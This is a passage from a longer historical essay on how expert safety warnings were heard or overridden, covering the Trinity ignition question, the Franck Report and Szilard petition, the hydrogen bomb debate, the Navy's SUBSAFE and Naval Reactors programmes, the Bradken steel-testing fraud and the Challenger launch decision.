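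LA-602 dates from 1946, a year after the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico. The people who let that test go ahead relied on earlier versions of the argument and on Bethe's confidence. The experiments came in the early 1950s, when physicists at Oak Ridge used a new accelerator to measure the fusion rates. No one told them directly why the numbers were wanted. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller's group had assumed.

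In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton, published the popular story that he was prepared to accept odds of ignition of up to three in a million. Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance of ignition, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller was less absolute, and in an interview for Web of Stories he put the wartime assurance against ignition at about one in a million and said that later work had improved it to one in many trillions.

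Everyone who checked the danger was also helping to build the bomb, and secrecy kept outsiders from seeing the calculations. Ord objects to this arrangement and points to the Castle Bravo test of 1954. The hydrogen bomb tested there exploded with three times the predicted force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing to the explosion. He argues that if the same laboratory could make that mistake after years of further work, nobody should have put the chance of a serious error in the earlier calculation below one in a hundred. He would have wanted a second team to work on the problem independently and a third to make the strongest case for stopping.

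The comparison with Castle Bravo is partly fair, because Teller's group also overlooked a reaction, in which neutrons from a bomb turn atmospheric nitrogen into radioactive carbon. This reaction had no bearing on ignition, though by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of radioactive carbon in the air, as Wiescher and Langanke note. But the designers of Castle Bravo were trying to predict a yield accurately, whereas Teller's group chose values for its uncertain numbers that made ignition seem more likely, which left much more room for error. Even so, using a second team would have taken little effort.

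The warning was wrong, but it counts as heeded. It may also have changed how the project was organised, because Teller recalled that Compton treated the danger as one of the main arguments for giving the bomb designers a separate place to work. None of the people involved was independent, but Oppenheimer had a superior who understood the physics, and a few theorists could settle the question on paper while everyone else carried on. They also got the answer they wanted, so we don't know what Compton would have done if they had confirmed the danger.

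### Bohr's approach to Churchill and Roosevelt

Scientists could not calculate how the bomb would affect relations between countries. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who helped found atomic theory, escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and became a consultant to the project. He expected the Soviet Union to build its own bomb. He wanted Britain and America to tell Stalin about their bomb before using it, while there was still some chance of agreeing on international control. Bohr held no government post, but he was famous enough to get meetings.

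Bohr met Churchill in May 1944, with Lindemann present. According to Physics World, Churchill asked Lindemann whether Bohr was talking about "politics or physics", and said that the new weapon was just a bigger bomb that made no difference to the principles of war. "He scolded us like two schoolboys," Bohr said afterwards, as quoted by Farmelo, a biographer of physicists. Bohr's courteous follow-up, *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944), praised the Anglo-American project and warned again of the competition to come.

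Roosevelt was much friendlier. Bohr reached him through Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and an old friend of the president, and left their meeting believing that Roosevelt would raise the idea with Churchill in September. Ord thinks that Bohr had won Roosevelt over and that Churchill then blocked the plan. Farmelo calls the meeting with Roosevelt fruitless. The agreement the two leaders reached at Roosevelt's house in Hyde Park on 18 or 19 September supports Farmelo, or at least suggests that Roosevelt's interest was not deep. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), as published by Atomic Archive, rejects the idea of telling the world about the bomb as a step towards international control. It also orders enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure that he leaked nothing to the Russians.

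Bush had no part in any of this. On 22 September Roosevelt called him to the White House without telling him the subject, and he found Lindemann already in the meeting. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) records that Roosevelt said Frankfurter had come to him worried about the bomb's future. Roosevelt had apparently claimed not to know what Frankfurter meant. The next day Bush discussed Bohr with General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the bomb project. Bush told his deputy, the chemist James Conant, that both men saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet about the more secret matters (*Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, Atomic Archive, 1944).

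Two days later Bush, who answered directly to Roosevelt as his scientific adviser, took his complaint to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. In another *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), he described himself as "much disturbed" that the president had apparently negotiated with Churchill about the bomb's post-war future with no technical adviser present except Lindemann, who was Churchill's.

Bush, unlike Bohr, could put the case to Stimson, and on 30 September he and Conant sent Stimson a paper whose argument was close to Bohr's. They argued that any country with good scientists could catch up in three or four years, and that an international body should oversee the exchange of atomic information. Nobody ordered enquiries into Bush and Conant, as had happened with Bohr. Their paper did not change policy, but Stimson took the subject seriously and raised it with the new president, Harry Truman,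 the following April.

Bohr's plan to tell Stalin about the project would have given away little because, as Ord points out, Soviet spies were already inside it. Churchill and Roosevelt did not know about the spies, and nobody knows even now whether Stalin would have bargained.

### The Chicago scientists and the use of the bomb

Compton's laboratory in Chicago had finished most of its share of the work by early 1945, and its scientists had time to worry about the bomb. That March Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had helped to draft Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt, prepared a memorandum for the president. He argued that the bomb's role after the war would matter more than its use during the war, and that its existence might leave America worse off. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt again, saying that he had "much confidence in Szilard's judgement", as CERN Courier reports. Roosevelt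 died on 12 April, before any meeting took place. The White House referred Szilard to James Byrnes, soon to be Truman's secretary of state, who disliked both Szilard and his argument.

In May Stimson had set up the Interim Committee, a small group of officials and advisers that included Bush and Conant, to consider the bomb's use and future control. A Scientific Panel of four physicists advised it: Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. Each had a leading part in making the bomb and knew as much about it as anyone. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

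Seven Chicago scientists under James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate, submitted the Franck Report on 11 June. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control and start an arms race. They proposed that America first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of observers from other countries. They also made the technical forecast that other nations might overcome America's head start in three or four years. The Soviet Union took four years, while Groves had expected it to need about twenty.

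Franck and Compton took the report to Washington but did not get to see Stimson, so they left it with his staff. Compton added a covering note objecting that the report overlooked the lives the bomb might save by ending the war and the warning its use would give the world. The note was honest, and Compton was entitled to his opinion, but he was also Franck's superior, he was introducing Franck's argument to the people who would judge it, and he sat on the panel they asked for a second opinion.

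The panel replied on 16 June that it could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. Its four members added that they had "no claim to special competence" in political, social or military problems. Yet they had judged not only whether a demonstration would work technically, which was a question for physicists, but also whether it would make Japan surrender, which was a question about the Japanese government. Soon afterwards Ralph Bard, the navy's under-secretary and a member of the Interim Committee, dissented in writing and proposed giving Japan a few days' warning. Despite his rank and access, he did not change the decision either.

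Szilard then tried to reach Truman directly with a petition. It asked him not to use the bomb unless America had published its surrender terms and Japan, knowing those terms, had refused them. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibility and the danger of an arms race. Seventy people, including Szilard, signed the final version, dated 17 July 1945.

Szilard agreed to send his petition to Truman through official channels. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, on 24 July, and Nichols forwarded it to Groves the next day. Groves kept it until 1 August and then had it delivered to Stimson's office, where it went into a file. Truman, who was about to sail home from the Potsdam conference in Germany, almost certainly never saw it. The United States dropped the first bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August.

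Better access might have got the signatories a refusal from Truman himself, but probably not much more. Groves loathed Szilard and had every reason to hold back the petition, but it reached him on 25 July, the day the order to bomb Japan went out. Even if he had flown it to Potsdam that afternoon, Truman would have had to reverse a decision already made, at the request of 70 people whose main argument Stimson's advisers had considered and rejected in June.

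### The advisory committee and the hydrogen bomb

Four years later some of the same physicists had the standing that Szilard had lacked. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress had put the bomb programme under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a General Advisory Committee to advise it on scientific and technical matters. The president appointed the committee's nine members. Oppenheimer chaired it, and Conant and Fermi were members.

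After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, Teller, Lawrence and others pressed for an all-out effort to build the "Super", a hydrogen bomb hundreds of times more powerful. The Commission asked the committee for its view. Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October, while the ninth was in Europe. They consulted the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a senior State Department official and an intelligence specialist before writing anything.

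The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported that none of its members would endorse a high-priority programme to develop the hydrogen bomb, and that all thought it would be wrong "at the present moment" to commit to an all-out effort. Oppenheimer, Conant and four others wanted America to renounce the weapon unconditionally. Fermi and Isidor Rabi instead wanted to invite other nations to join in a pledge, and thought physical detection would probably expose any country that broke it by preparing a test.

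The technical part of the report was careful and not especially discouraging. The members judged that an imaginative, concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Only an actual test could show whether a design worked. Once a design worked, only the difficulty of delivering the weapon would limit its power, because the builders could keep adding deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. The members could not say whether it would do more damage per dollar than ordinary atomic bombs.

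They put their views on whether to build the Super in two signed annexes, "attached to the report, but not a part of it". The majority wrote that the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh" any military advantage, and that America's existing bombs would be an adequate reply to a Soviet Super. Fermi and Rabi, in the other annex, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". This separation let a reader accept the estimate of feasibility and reject the moral argument, or the reverse, which Lindemann's ten-line minutes had not allowed.

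The advice also reached its intended recipients. The five commissioners split three to two against the programme and told Truman that the question could not "be finally resolved within the Commission", according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* (1949). The advisory committee reconsidered the matter in December, and no member wished to change position. Truman asked the secretaries of state and defence and the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, to advise him together. They met him on 31 January 1950, for seven minutes by Lilienthal's account. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, was told that they could, and said that America had no choice but to go ahead.

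He disagreed with the committee about whether America would be safer, or better, without the weapon, not about the physics. If anything, the estimate of "better than even" strengthened the case for building it, since the Soviet Union could probably build such a weapon too if America could. The refusals of 1944 and 1945 were also disagreements about policy, not physics. Of these warnings, only the one about igniting the air concerned the risk that the technology would do something its makers did not intend, and it was the only one to get a full technical answer.

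The two kinds of question are less separate than this suggests. The committee said that its reasons came "in large part" from the technical nature of the weapon. Feasibility was also in real doubt, and in August 1950 Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) still called it impossible to say whether any such weapon would work. The first full-scale test came in November 1952, with a design that Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had devised only the year before. The five-year estimate therefore held up well, but the larger group was too doubtful when it called it "by no means certain" that the Russians would have one within a decade, since they tested theirs in 1955.

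### The case for leaving it to elected leaders

The scientists disagreed with one another, which is perhaps the best reason for somebody else to decide. Franck wanted a demonstration of the bomb, and the Scientific Panel did not. Oppenheimer opposed the Super, and Teller campaigned for it. Truman could not have settled either question by listening to "the physicists". They differed over what Stalin would do, what would make Japan surrender, and how many deaths could be justified and by what, and training in physics does not equip anyone to answer those questions. Truman, unlike Oppenheimer, was also accountable to voters, who could remove him from office.

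Truman may also have been right about the Soviet Union. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Soviet work on such a weapon had begun before Truman's decision. But Herbert York, a physicist who had run a nuclear weapons laboratory, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct and that America could safely have waited. By late 1952 America had tested an ordinary fission bomb of 500 kilotons, more than thirty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. York thought this would have been enough to deter the Soviet Union while America caught up on the hydrogen bomb. He is persuasive about the military risk of waiting, but he does not show that the Soviet Union would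 have waited too.

One problem with the argument from democracy is that hardly any voters knew there was a decision to make. Truman decided on the atomic bomb in complete secrecy and on the hydrogen bomb in near-complete secrecy. It was the advisers who asked the government to declassify enough about the hydrogen bomb for a public statement. An elected leader can also have the right to overrule experts and still have a duty to hear them first. Truman heard them in 1950, but he did not see the petition in 1945, through no fault of his own.

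In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission held a hearing on whether Oppenheimer was a security risk. The case against him included his advice against the hydrogen bomb as well as his old left-wing associations. He lost his clearance, and with it access to the secrets he would have needed to give further advice.

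## The US Navy's submarine programmes after the loss of Thresher

Tizard, Bohr and Oppenheimer could advise their governments but had no power to stop anything. The US Navy gave some of its engineers that power after Thresher, a new nuclear submarine, sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern US coast. All 129 people aboard died.

Nobody knows exactly why Thresher sank, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints that had to withstand full sea pressure. During its last stay in a shipyard, inspectors checked 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the understanding that the checks would not delay the ship. Fourteen per cent of those were substandard. If the rest were no better, Thresher went to sea with more than 400 bad joints.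 The Navy believes that at least one gave way and flooded the engine room, and that spray then short-circuited electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. Ice probably blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the submarine up.

The ultrasound results amounted to a warning, but under the terms of the inspection they could not hold up the ship.

### Three approvals for one submarine

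Less than two months after the loss of Thresher, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme for certifying that submarines are safe to dive. It covers only keeping seawater out and making sure that a submarine can recover if some gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

Three offices have separate powers under SUBSAFE. The programme manager runs the building or overhaul of a submarine and is responsible for its cost and schedule. The technical authority consists of engineers whom the Navy has formally put in charge of particular subjects. They set the technical requirements, and a programme manager must apply to them to depart from one. The safety and quality assurance office audits the work and the records. When a submarine is ready for sea trials, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official with representatives of the other two offices present.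 Any of the three can stop the certification until the problem is resolved.

The Navy separated the powers of its submarine programme managers and its safety office more fully than their reporting lines. A NASA team that studied the programme found that managers of new submarines answered to an assistant secretary of the Navy, while the safety office answered through the uniformed chain to the Chief of Naval Operations (NASA, 2002). But managers of overhauls had the same boss as the safety office, and in late 2002 one rear admiral held the senior submarine post in both chains. Much of the safety staff's independence therefore came from the rule that certification needed their agreement.

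SUBSAFE requires those who say that a submarine is safe to prove it with "objective quality evidence", meaning statements of fact based on observations, measurements or tests that somebody else can verify. Examples are weld records, pressure-test results and signed work forms. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy cannot certify a submarine without such evidence, however skilled the workers were.

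### Following one valve

Suppose a shipyard replaces a seawater valve during a long overhaul. Before anyone removes the old valve, the yard opens a record of the job. The people who authorise, carry out and test the work all sign the record, and an independent reviewer checks that it is complete.

Towards the end of the overhaul, auditors from the safety office choose at least three critical components and trace each one back to its origins. If they choose a valve, they ask who installed it, who inspected it and whether both had the right training. They also ask for the toughness tests on the batch of metal it came from. If the tests show that the metal falls slightly short of the requirement, the auditors record this on an audit card. If the fault is serious enough, the yard has to resolve it before the crew can begin their dockside rehearsal for sea.

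The programme manager cannot waive the requirement, even if the programme is weeks behind schedule. The manager can either fit another valve or ask the technical authority for a waiver. The authority's engineers may refuse, or they may approve the valve with conditions, such as a limit on the submarine's depth or speed until a yard replaces it. The Navy has delegated some of these decisions to the shipyards for minor faults. It rarely grants a waiver of a SUBSAFE requirement on a new submarine, and the safety office must also agree.

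The conditional waiver probably makes the veto easier to use. An engineer who could only approve the valve or keep the submarine in dock would be under great pressure to approve it. A depth limit lets the submarine sail but still gives the Navy a reason to fix the fault.

Even then, seven parties have to agree before the rehearsal, including representatives of the ship and its squadron. The submarine can operate without restrictions only after a second review, which follows the sea trials.

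### Naval Reactors

The Navy runs its nuclear reactors quite differently, with the line of command itself serving as the technical authority. Hyman Rickover, an engineer and admiral, founded the organisation now called Naval Reactors in the late 1940s and directed it for 34 years. Its director is responsible for every aspect of the reactors, from design and crew training to maintenance and disposal, and for the programme's budgets and schedules as well as its safety.

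Several rules protect the director from outside pressure. The director is a four-star admiral who serves for eight years, the longest fixed term in the American armed forces, according to NASA (2003), whose team studied Naval Reactors after SUBSAFE. The director also holds posts in both the Navy and the Department of Energy, an arrangement that began when Rickover worked for the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission at once. Within the Navy, the director can go straight to the secretary on nuclear matters. The Department of Energy owns the two laboratories that design the reactors. An admiral who wanted a ship finished quickly would find it hard to pressure a director with such a long term and the backing of a second department.

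The rules also require people inside the organisation to voice disagreement. An engineer who drafts a decision sends it to every specialist it affects, and a pink copy goes to the director. Each specialist must be satisfied with the whole decision as well as the part in their own field. If they cannot agree, the objectors write a dissent, and the director discusses it with them before deciding or ordering more analysis. The laboratories must make recommendations without first clearing them with headquarters, and must include any dissenting view and the reasons for rejecting it. When nobody disagrees, managers are supposed to look for the opposing case themselves. Rickover wanted important arguments in writing because "weaknesses overlooked in oral discussion become painfully obvious on the written page".

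Naval Reactors has a safety section, but its head is one of about 25 section heads and has no special veto. If the section loses an argument with the designers, it can take the dispute to the director like anyone else. Vetoes do exist lower down, when a new reactor is tested. The shipyard, the crew, the design laboratory and the local Naval Reactors office each have a representative in a group that must be unanimous, and any representative can stop an unsafe operation.

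The obvious weakness is that a bad director could do a lot of damage in an eight-year term. Like Lindemann, the director has great authority and few people can check it, though the engineers at Naval Reactors can at least see the calculations and object in writing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian reactors, reviews new designs, but reactor safety gets little other outside review.

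### The loss record

The US Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. It lost one more in the next 40 years, up to October 2003, when Sullivan testified. At the earlier rate, it would have lost about 13 in that time.

Scorpion sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. It did not have SUBSAFE certification, so the Navy can say that it has never lost a certified submarine. Sullivan added that the evidence pointed to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have prevented. This was the Navy's judgement of its own programme, but the improvement would still be large if Scorpion were counted against SUBSAFE.

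Luck is a poor explanation for a fall from 13 expected losses to one, but the two periods are hard to compare because the earlier one includes two world wars and some very primitive submarines. An average over 48 years also hides any improvement that began before 1963. Losses per year at sea would be a better measure than losses per calendar year.

By 2003, Naval Reactors had logged more than 5,400 reactor-years without a reactor accident, but it had no earlier period with which to compare this record.

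The dates also make it harder to credit SUBSAFE's record to its three-way division of power. The Navy had audited submarine work since 1963, but it did not set up the independent safety and quality office until September 1985. For more than half of the 40 years, then, the record was good even though one of the three offices did not yet exist in its present form.

The new office soon found faults, and a senior review group then examined the whole programme. The group found that past success had made people complacent, and that they had begun to treat standards as goals. This supports the case for independent auditors, who noticed a decline that the record of losses did not show. However, the formal requirements had not prevented the decline.

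### Structure and the other explanations

In its *Report Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board held up both Navy programmes as models for NASA. The board argued that managers responsible for cost and schedule should not also own the safety requirements or decide when to waive them. NASA's space shuttle programme manager had all of these responsibilities. The board also found that dissenting opinions had trouble moving up NASA's hierarchy, and it recommended that the agency create an independent technical authority.

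NASA's own team, reporting a month earlier, had noticed something awkward for this argument. In its structure, Naval Reactors was more like the shuttle programme than like SUBSAFE. The difference shows in how each programme settled technical disputes:

| Programme | Normal way to settle a dispute | If that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle | Programme manager decided after hearing the engineering and safety directors, who had no veto | Directors could appeal to the head of their NASA centre |
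| Naval Reactors | Technical sections agreed or recorded a dissent | Director decided |
| New submarines (SUBSAFE) | Programme manager and technical authority had to agree | Dispute went up as far as an assistant secretary of the Navy |
| Submarine overhauls (SUBSAFE) | Programme manager and technical authority had to agree | Dispute went up to the head of the Navy's ship engineering command |

Project officers and technical heads at Naval Reactors answer to the same director, who is also responsible for the schedule, although the Columbia Accident Investigation Board could reply that the project officers do not own the technical requirements. If Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE both succeeded, separating the engineers from the programme's chain of command cannot be essential. In both, a manager under schedule pressure cannot overrule the engineers by acting alone. Both also belong to the same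 navy, so they may have succeeded for reasons that have little to do with either structure.

Money may be part of the reason for SUBSAFE's record, but it cannot be all of it, because the record survived cuts to the Navy. NASA's team called SUBSAFE relatively immune to budget pressure because without certification there is no submarine. Still, in the early 1990s orders at Electric Boat, one of the Navy's two submarine builders, fell from five a year to one every two years. By 1998 the command responsible for ship engineering was losing about 750 engineers a year, and in 2003 Sullivan was still worried about having enough of them.

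The narrow mission probably helped more. Both programmes concentrate on a few dangers in one kind of machine. In 2001 the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, listed what others could learn from Naval Reactors and put "focused mission, strong leadership" first. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board later quoted the passage approvingly.

Submarine technology was also stable, with each class building on the last, whereas the shuttle had spent only about three years in orbit in total. Long experience lets the Navy write requirements that shipyards can meet, while NASA often wrote goals that it expected some designs to miss. NASA would therefore have granted more waivers even with equally strict engineers. Naval reactors also have wide safety margins, and their faults usually develop slowly. Flooding can sink a submarine in minutes, so tolerant design does more to explain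 the record of Naval Reactors than that of SUBSAFE.

The Navy chooses its people carefully and gives many of them a personal stake in safety. The director of Naval Reactors interviews every engineer who applies to headquarters and every officer who applies to run a reactor at sea. Many submarine designers and senior managers go on sea trials, so they could die with the crew if they had approved an unsafe hull.

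Some of this depends on structure, since a director on a two-year posting could hardly build up a staff over decades. But the investigators chose these programmes as models because they had succeeded, and did not look for organisations with the same structure that had failed. Without that comparison, it is impossible to say how much the structure contributed to the programmes' success.

### The Bradken foundry

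A serious failure was already under way while the investigators were praising the Navy. Elaine Thomas was director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, that cast steel for submarine hulls. KNKX (2022) reported that from 1985 to 2017 she falsified strength and toughness results for about half the steel the foundry made for the Navy. Many of the castings had failed their laboratory tests, according to the Justice Department's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022). Bradken, which had owned the foundry since 2008, was the Navy's leading supplier of such castings.

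Bradken learned of the fraud in 2017 and disclosed its findings to the Navy, The Daily Herald reported. The company later paid $10.8 million to settle with the Justice Department, which counted more than 200 batches of steel with false results. Thomas pleaded guilty to major fraud, and in February 2022 a judge sentenced her to two and a half years in prison. By then the Navy had spent $14 million and 50,000 engineering hours assessing the parts and the risk, according to Fox News.

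The fraud began in the same year that the Navy set up its independent safety office, and lasted 32 years. An auditor who traced a casting back to its origins would have found its toughness results in order. SUBSAFE is good at catching a missing record or a measurement honestly recorded as too low, but here it relied on Thomas, the laboratory director, to report results truthfully. Thomas had the technical authority to reject a casting but worked for the company selling the steel, which a rejection would hurt.

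The case also weakens the argument that the lack of losses among certified submarines shows certification works. When Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that no certified submarine had ever sunk, Thomas had been falsifying results for 18 years. The clean record cannot be evidence that the foundry's steel met the Navy's requirements, because much of the steel did not. Safety margins in the design, or the rarity of the collisions for which the Navy wanted tough steel, may partly explain the record that people credited to certification. The auditors could have looked for this kind of fraud by sending a few samples from each supplier to a second laboratory.

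## Challenger and the engineers who objected to the launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised NASA not to launch in the cold. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, later questioned most of the people involved.

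### The joint and its rubber rings

Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a stack of four steel cases filled with solid fuel. A pair of thin rubber O-rings ran round the booster at each "field joint", where two cases met, to keep the burning gas inside. When the motor lit, the gas pressure was supposed to push the primary ring into the gap between the metal parts and seal it, with the secondary ring as a backup.

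In a 1977 test, pressure bent the metal parts apart, although Thiokol had expected it to push them together. This widened the gap just as the rings had to fill it. Thiokol did not think this mattered much. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in Alabama that managed the boosters, disagreed. One of them, Leon Ray, drafted a memo in 1979 calling Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The Rogers Commission found no reply to the memo.

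In December 1982 Marshall reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", meaning that a single failure could destroy the shuttle and its crew. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so headquarters signed a waiver the following March. Several managers still believed that the secondary ring would almost always work.

### Boisjoly's memo

Hot gas was never supposed to touch the rings, but from early 1984 it often damaged them. In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest of any launch up to then. Gas blew past the primary ring in two field joints and turned the grease behind it "jet black", in the words of Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who inspected the joints.

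Thiokol then tested how quickly a squeezed ring sprang back when the metal moved away from it. At 100°F the ring never lost contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In a real booster the secondary ring had little chance of sealing after the first third of a second.

That June, inspectors found that on an April flight the primary ring in another joint, at the nozzle, had never sealed, and that gas had begun to erode the secondary ring. On 31 July Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, that if this happened in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held. He warned that a failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order" and asked for a full team to fix the seals.

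Thiokol partly heeded the memo. Lund announced a task force three weeks later, and in August managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on the damage. They called the weak backup in the field joint the most critical problem, but said it was safe to keep flying while engineers worked on it. The shuttle flew five more times before Challenger's last launch. In October Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a report on the task force with the word "HELP!" because other departments kept delaying its work. He came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals. He told the commission that he had said so, but "not to the right people".

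There was also a formal veto. After the nozzle damage, Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, placed a "launch constraint" on later flights, which barred them until someone resolved the problem or justified flying with it. He then waived the constraint himself for six flights in a row. He was also responsible for having the boosters ready on time, so the veto was not independent of the schedule. NASA's rules required his office to report the constraint to the managers above him, but it did not.

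### The evening before the launch

On 27 January forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. A Marshall manager asked whether Thiokol had any concerns about the cold, and Ebeling called together the company's engineers in Utah, who were alarmed. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site in Florida, arranged a telephone conference and told his colleagues that this should be an engineering decision, not one for programme managers.

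NASA's launch decisions passed through four levels. Contractors certified their hardware at Level IV, and each level above reviewed what it received from the one below.

```
Level I     Jesse Moore, head of space flight, headquarters      not told
Level II    Arnold Aldrich, shuttle programme manager, Houston   not told
======================= the objection stopped here =======================
Level III   Stanley Reinartz, shuttle projects manager, Marshall on the call
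            Lawrence Mulloy, booster project manager, Marshall   on the call
Level IV    Thiokol's managers                                   reversed it
            Thiokol's engineers                                  objected
```

After a short first call, Reinartz's deputy thought that Thiokol wanted a delay and suggested warning Aldrich. Reinartz understood only that some questions needed looking into. He later confirmed to the commission that the decision not to take the matter to Level II was his.

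The main call began at 8.45 p.m. with 34 participants in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Boisjoly explained that cold would harden the rings and make them seal more slowly, like plugging a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. Lund then gave Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the rings below 53°F.

The engineers had chosen 53°F because it was the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. They had no calculation showing that the joint would fail below it. Someone on the call pointed out that gas had also got past the rings on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that he had seen the parts from both flights and that those from the cold flight were much worse, but he couldn't put a number on his concern when asked. Mulloy could also point to a ground firing at 40°F and to laboratory tests in which rings had sealed at 30°F, though not in a real joint.

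Better evidence was available. The managers saw no pattern in the temperatures of the flights with damaged rings, but they left out the flights with no damage. The commission later included all 24 earlier flights. Its table also shows that the four coldest flights came after NASA had raised the pressure of a leak test. The test blew holes in the joint's protective putty, so the higher pressure, rather than the cold, might have caused the damage. The second row below therefore covers only flights after that change.

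| Flights with damage to a field joint | 63°F or colder | 66°F or warmer |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 earlier flights | 4 of 4 | 3 of 20 |
| The 15 flights after the change in the leak test | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the six damaged flights among the last 15 would include all four of the coldest would be only about 1 in 90. This calculation would have given Boisjoly the number he lacked, though it would not have shown that the joint would fail at 30°F. Damage is uncertain for one of the 20 warm flights in the first row, because its boosters sank before anyone could inspect them.

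George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation. Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch, though witnesses remembered his exact words differently. He explained afterwards that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. Mulloy could reasonably ask for good grounds for such a rule, but its timing had no bearing on whether the seals would work.

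Hardy also said that he would not recommend launching against Thiokol's advice. This in effect gave the company a veto, which neither Tizard nor Szilard ever had. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, asked for five minutes to confer in private, and Thiokol muted its line for about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they saw that they were not persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol executive present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other manager then made the decision without the engineers.

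They reasoned that a primary ring could lose three times as much rubber as one had in the worst case so far and still seal, and that the secondary ring was in position as a backup if it didn't. But NASA had officially stopped relying on the secondary ring three years earlier.

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly thought he had done all he could and that managers were entitled to decide. Because the line had been muted, the people in Alabama and Florida did not know he and Thompson still objected. McDonald kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz in Florida and said he would not want to explain this launch to a board of inquiry, but they told him it was not his concern.

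Half an hour later Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich to discuss ice on the launch pad and the weather at sea, which might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. They did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy told the commission that the seals were a Level III matter that Level III had resolved, and that no launch rule had required him to report it. A general on the commission replied that if he had argued for two hours about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

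William Lucas, the director of Marshall, knew more than Aldrich. He heard at 5 a.m. that some people at Thiokol had wanted to wait until the temperature reached 53°F and that the company now recommended launching. He told neither Aldrich nor Moore, because he was outside the reporting channel. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that the top officials would have launched if they had known everything. That may be right, but it is easy for an official to believe after an accident.

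### Proving that the launch was unsafe

NASA's review process put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to fly, since each contractor had to certify in writing that its hardware was ready. On the call, the burden shifted to those who objected. Boisjoly testified that it was "up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Lund told the commission, "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." He said that Marshall had always made Thiokol defend its readiness to fly, and that he didn't notice the reversal until days later.

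Nobody could have proved that the seals would fail. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that such a proof would have been wrong, because five of them held. But one failed joint was enough to destroy the shuttle. Under the Navy's SUBSAFE rules, described in the previous section, a programme manager would have had to produce evidence that the joint worked at the forecast temperature, and there was none.

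No one at NASA seems to have decided to reverse the burden of proof. Thiokol had signed its certificate of readiness on 9 January without mentioning the O-rings, so by the 27th its engineers were asking NASA to undo an approval. Someone who objects after an approval will usually seem to be the one who owes an explanation, regardless of the written procedure.

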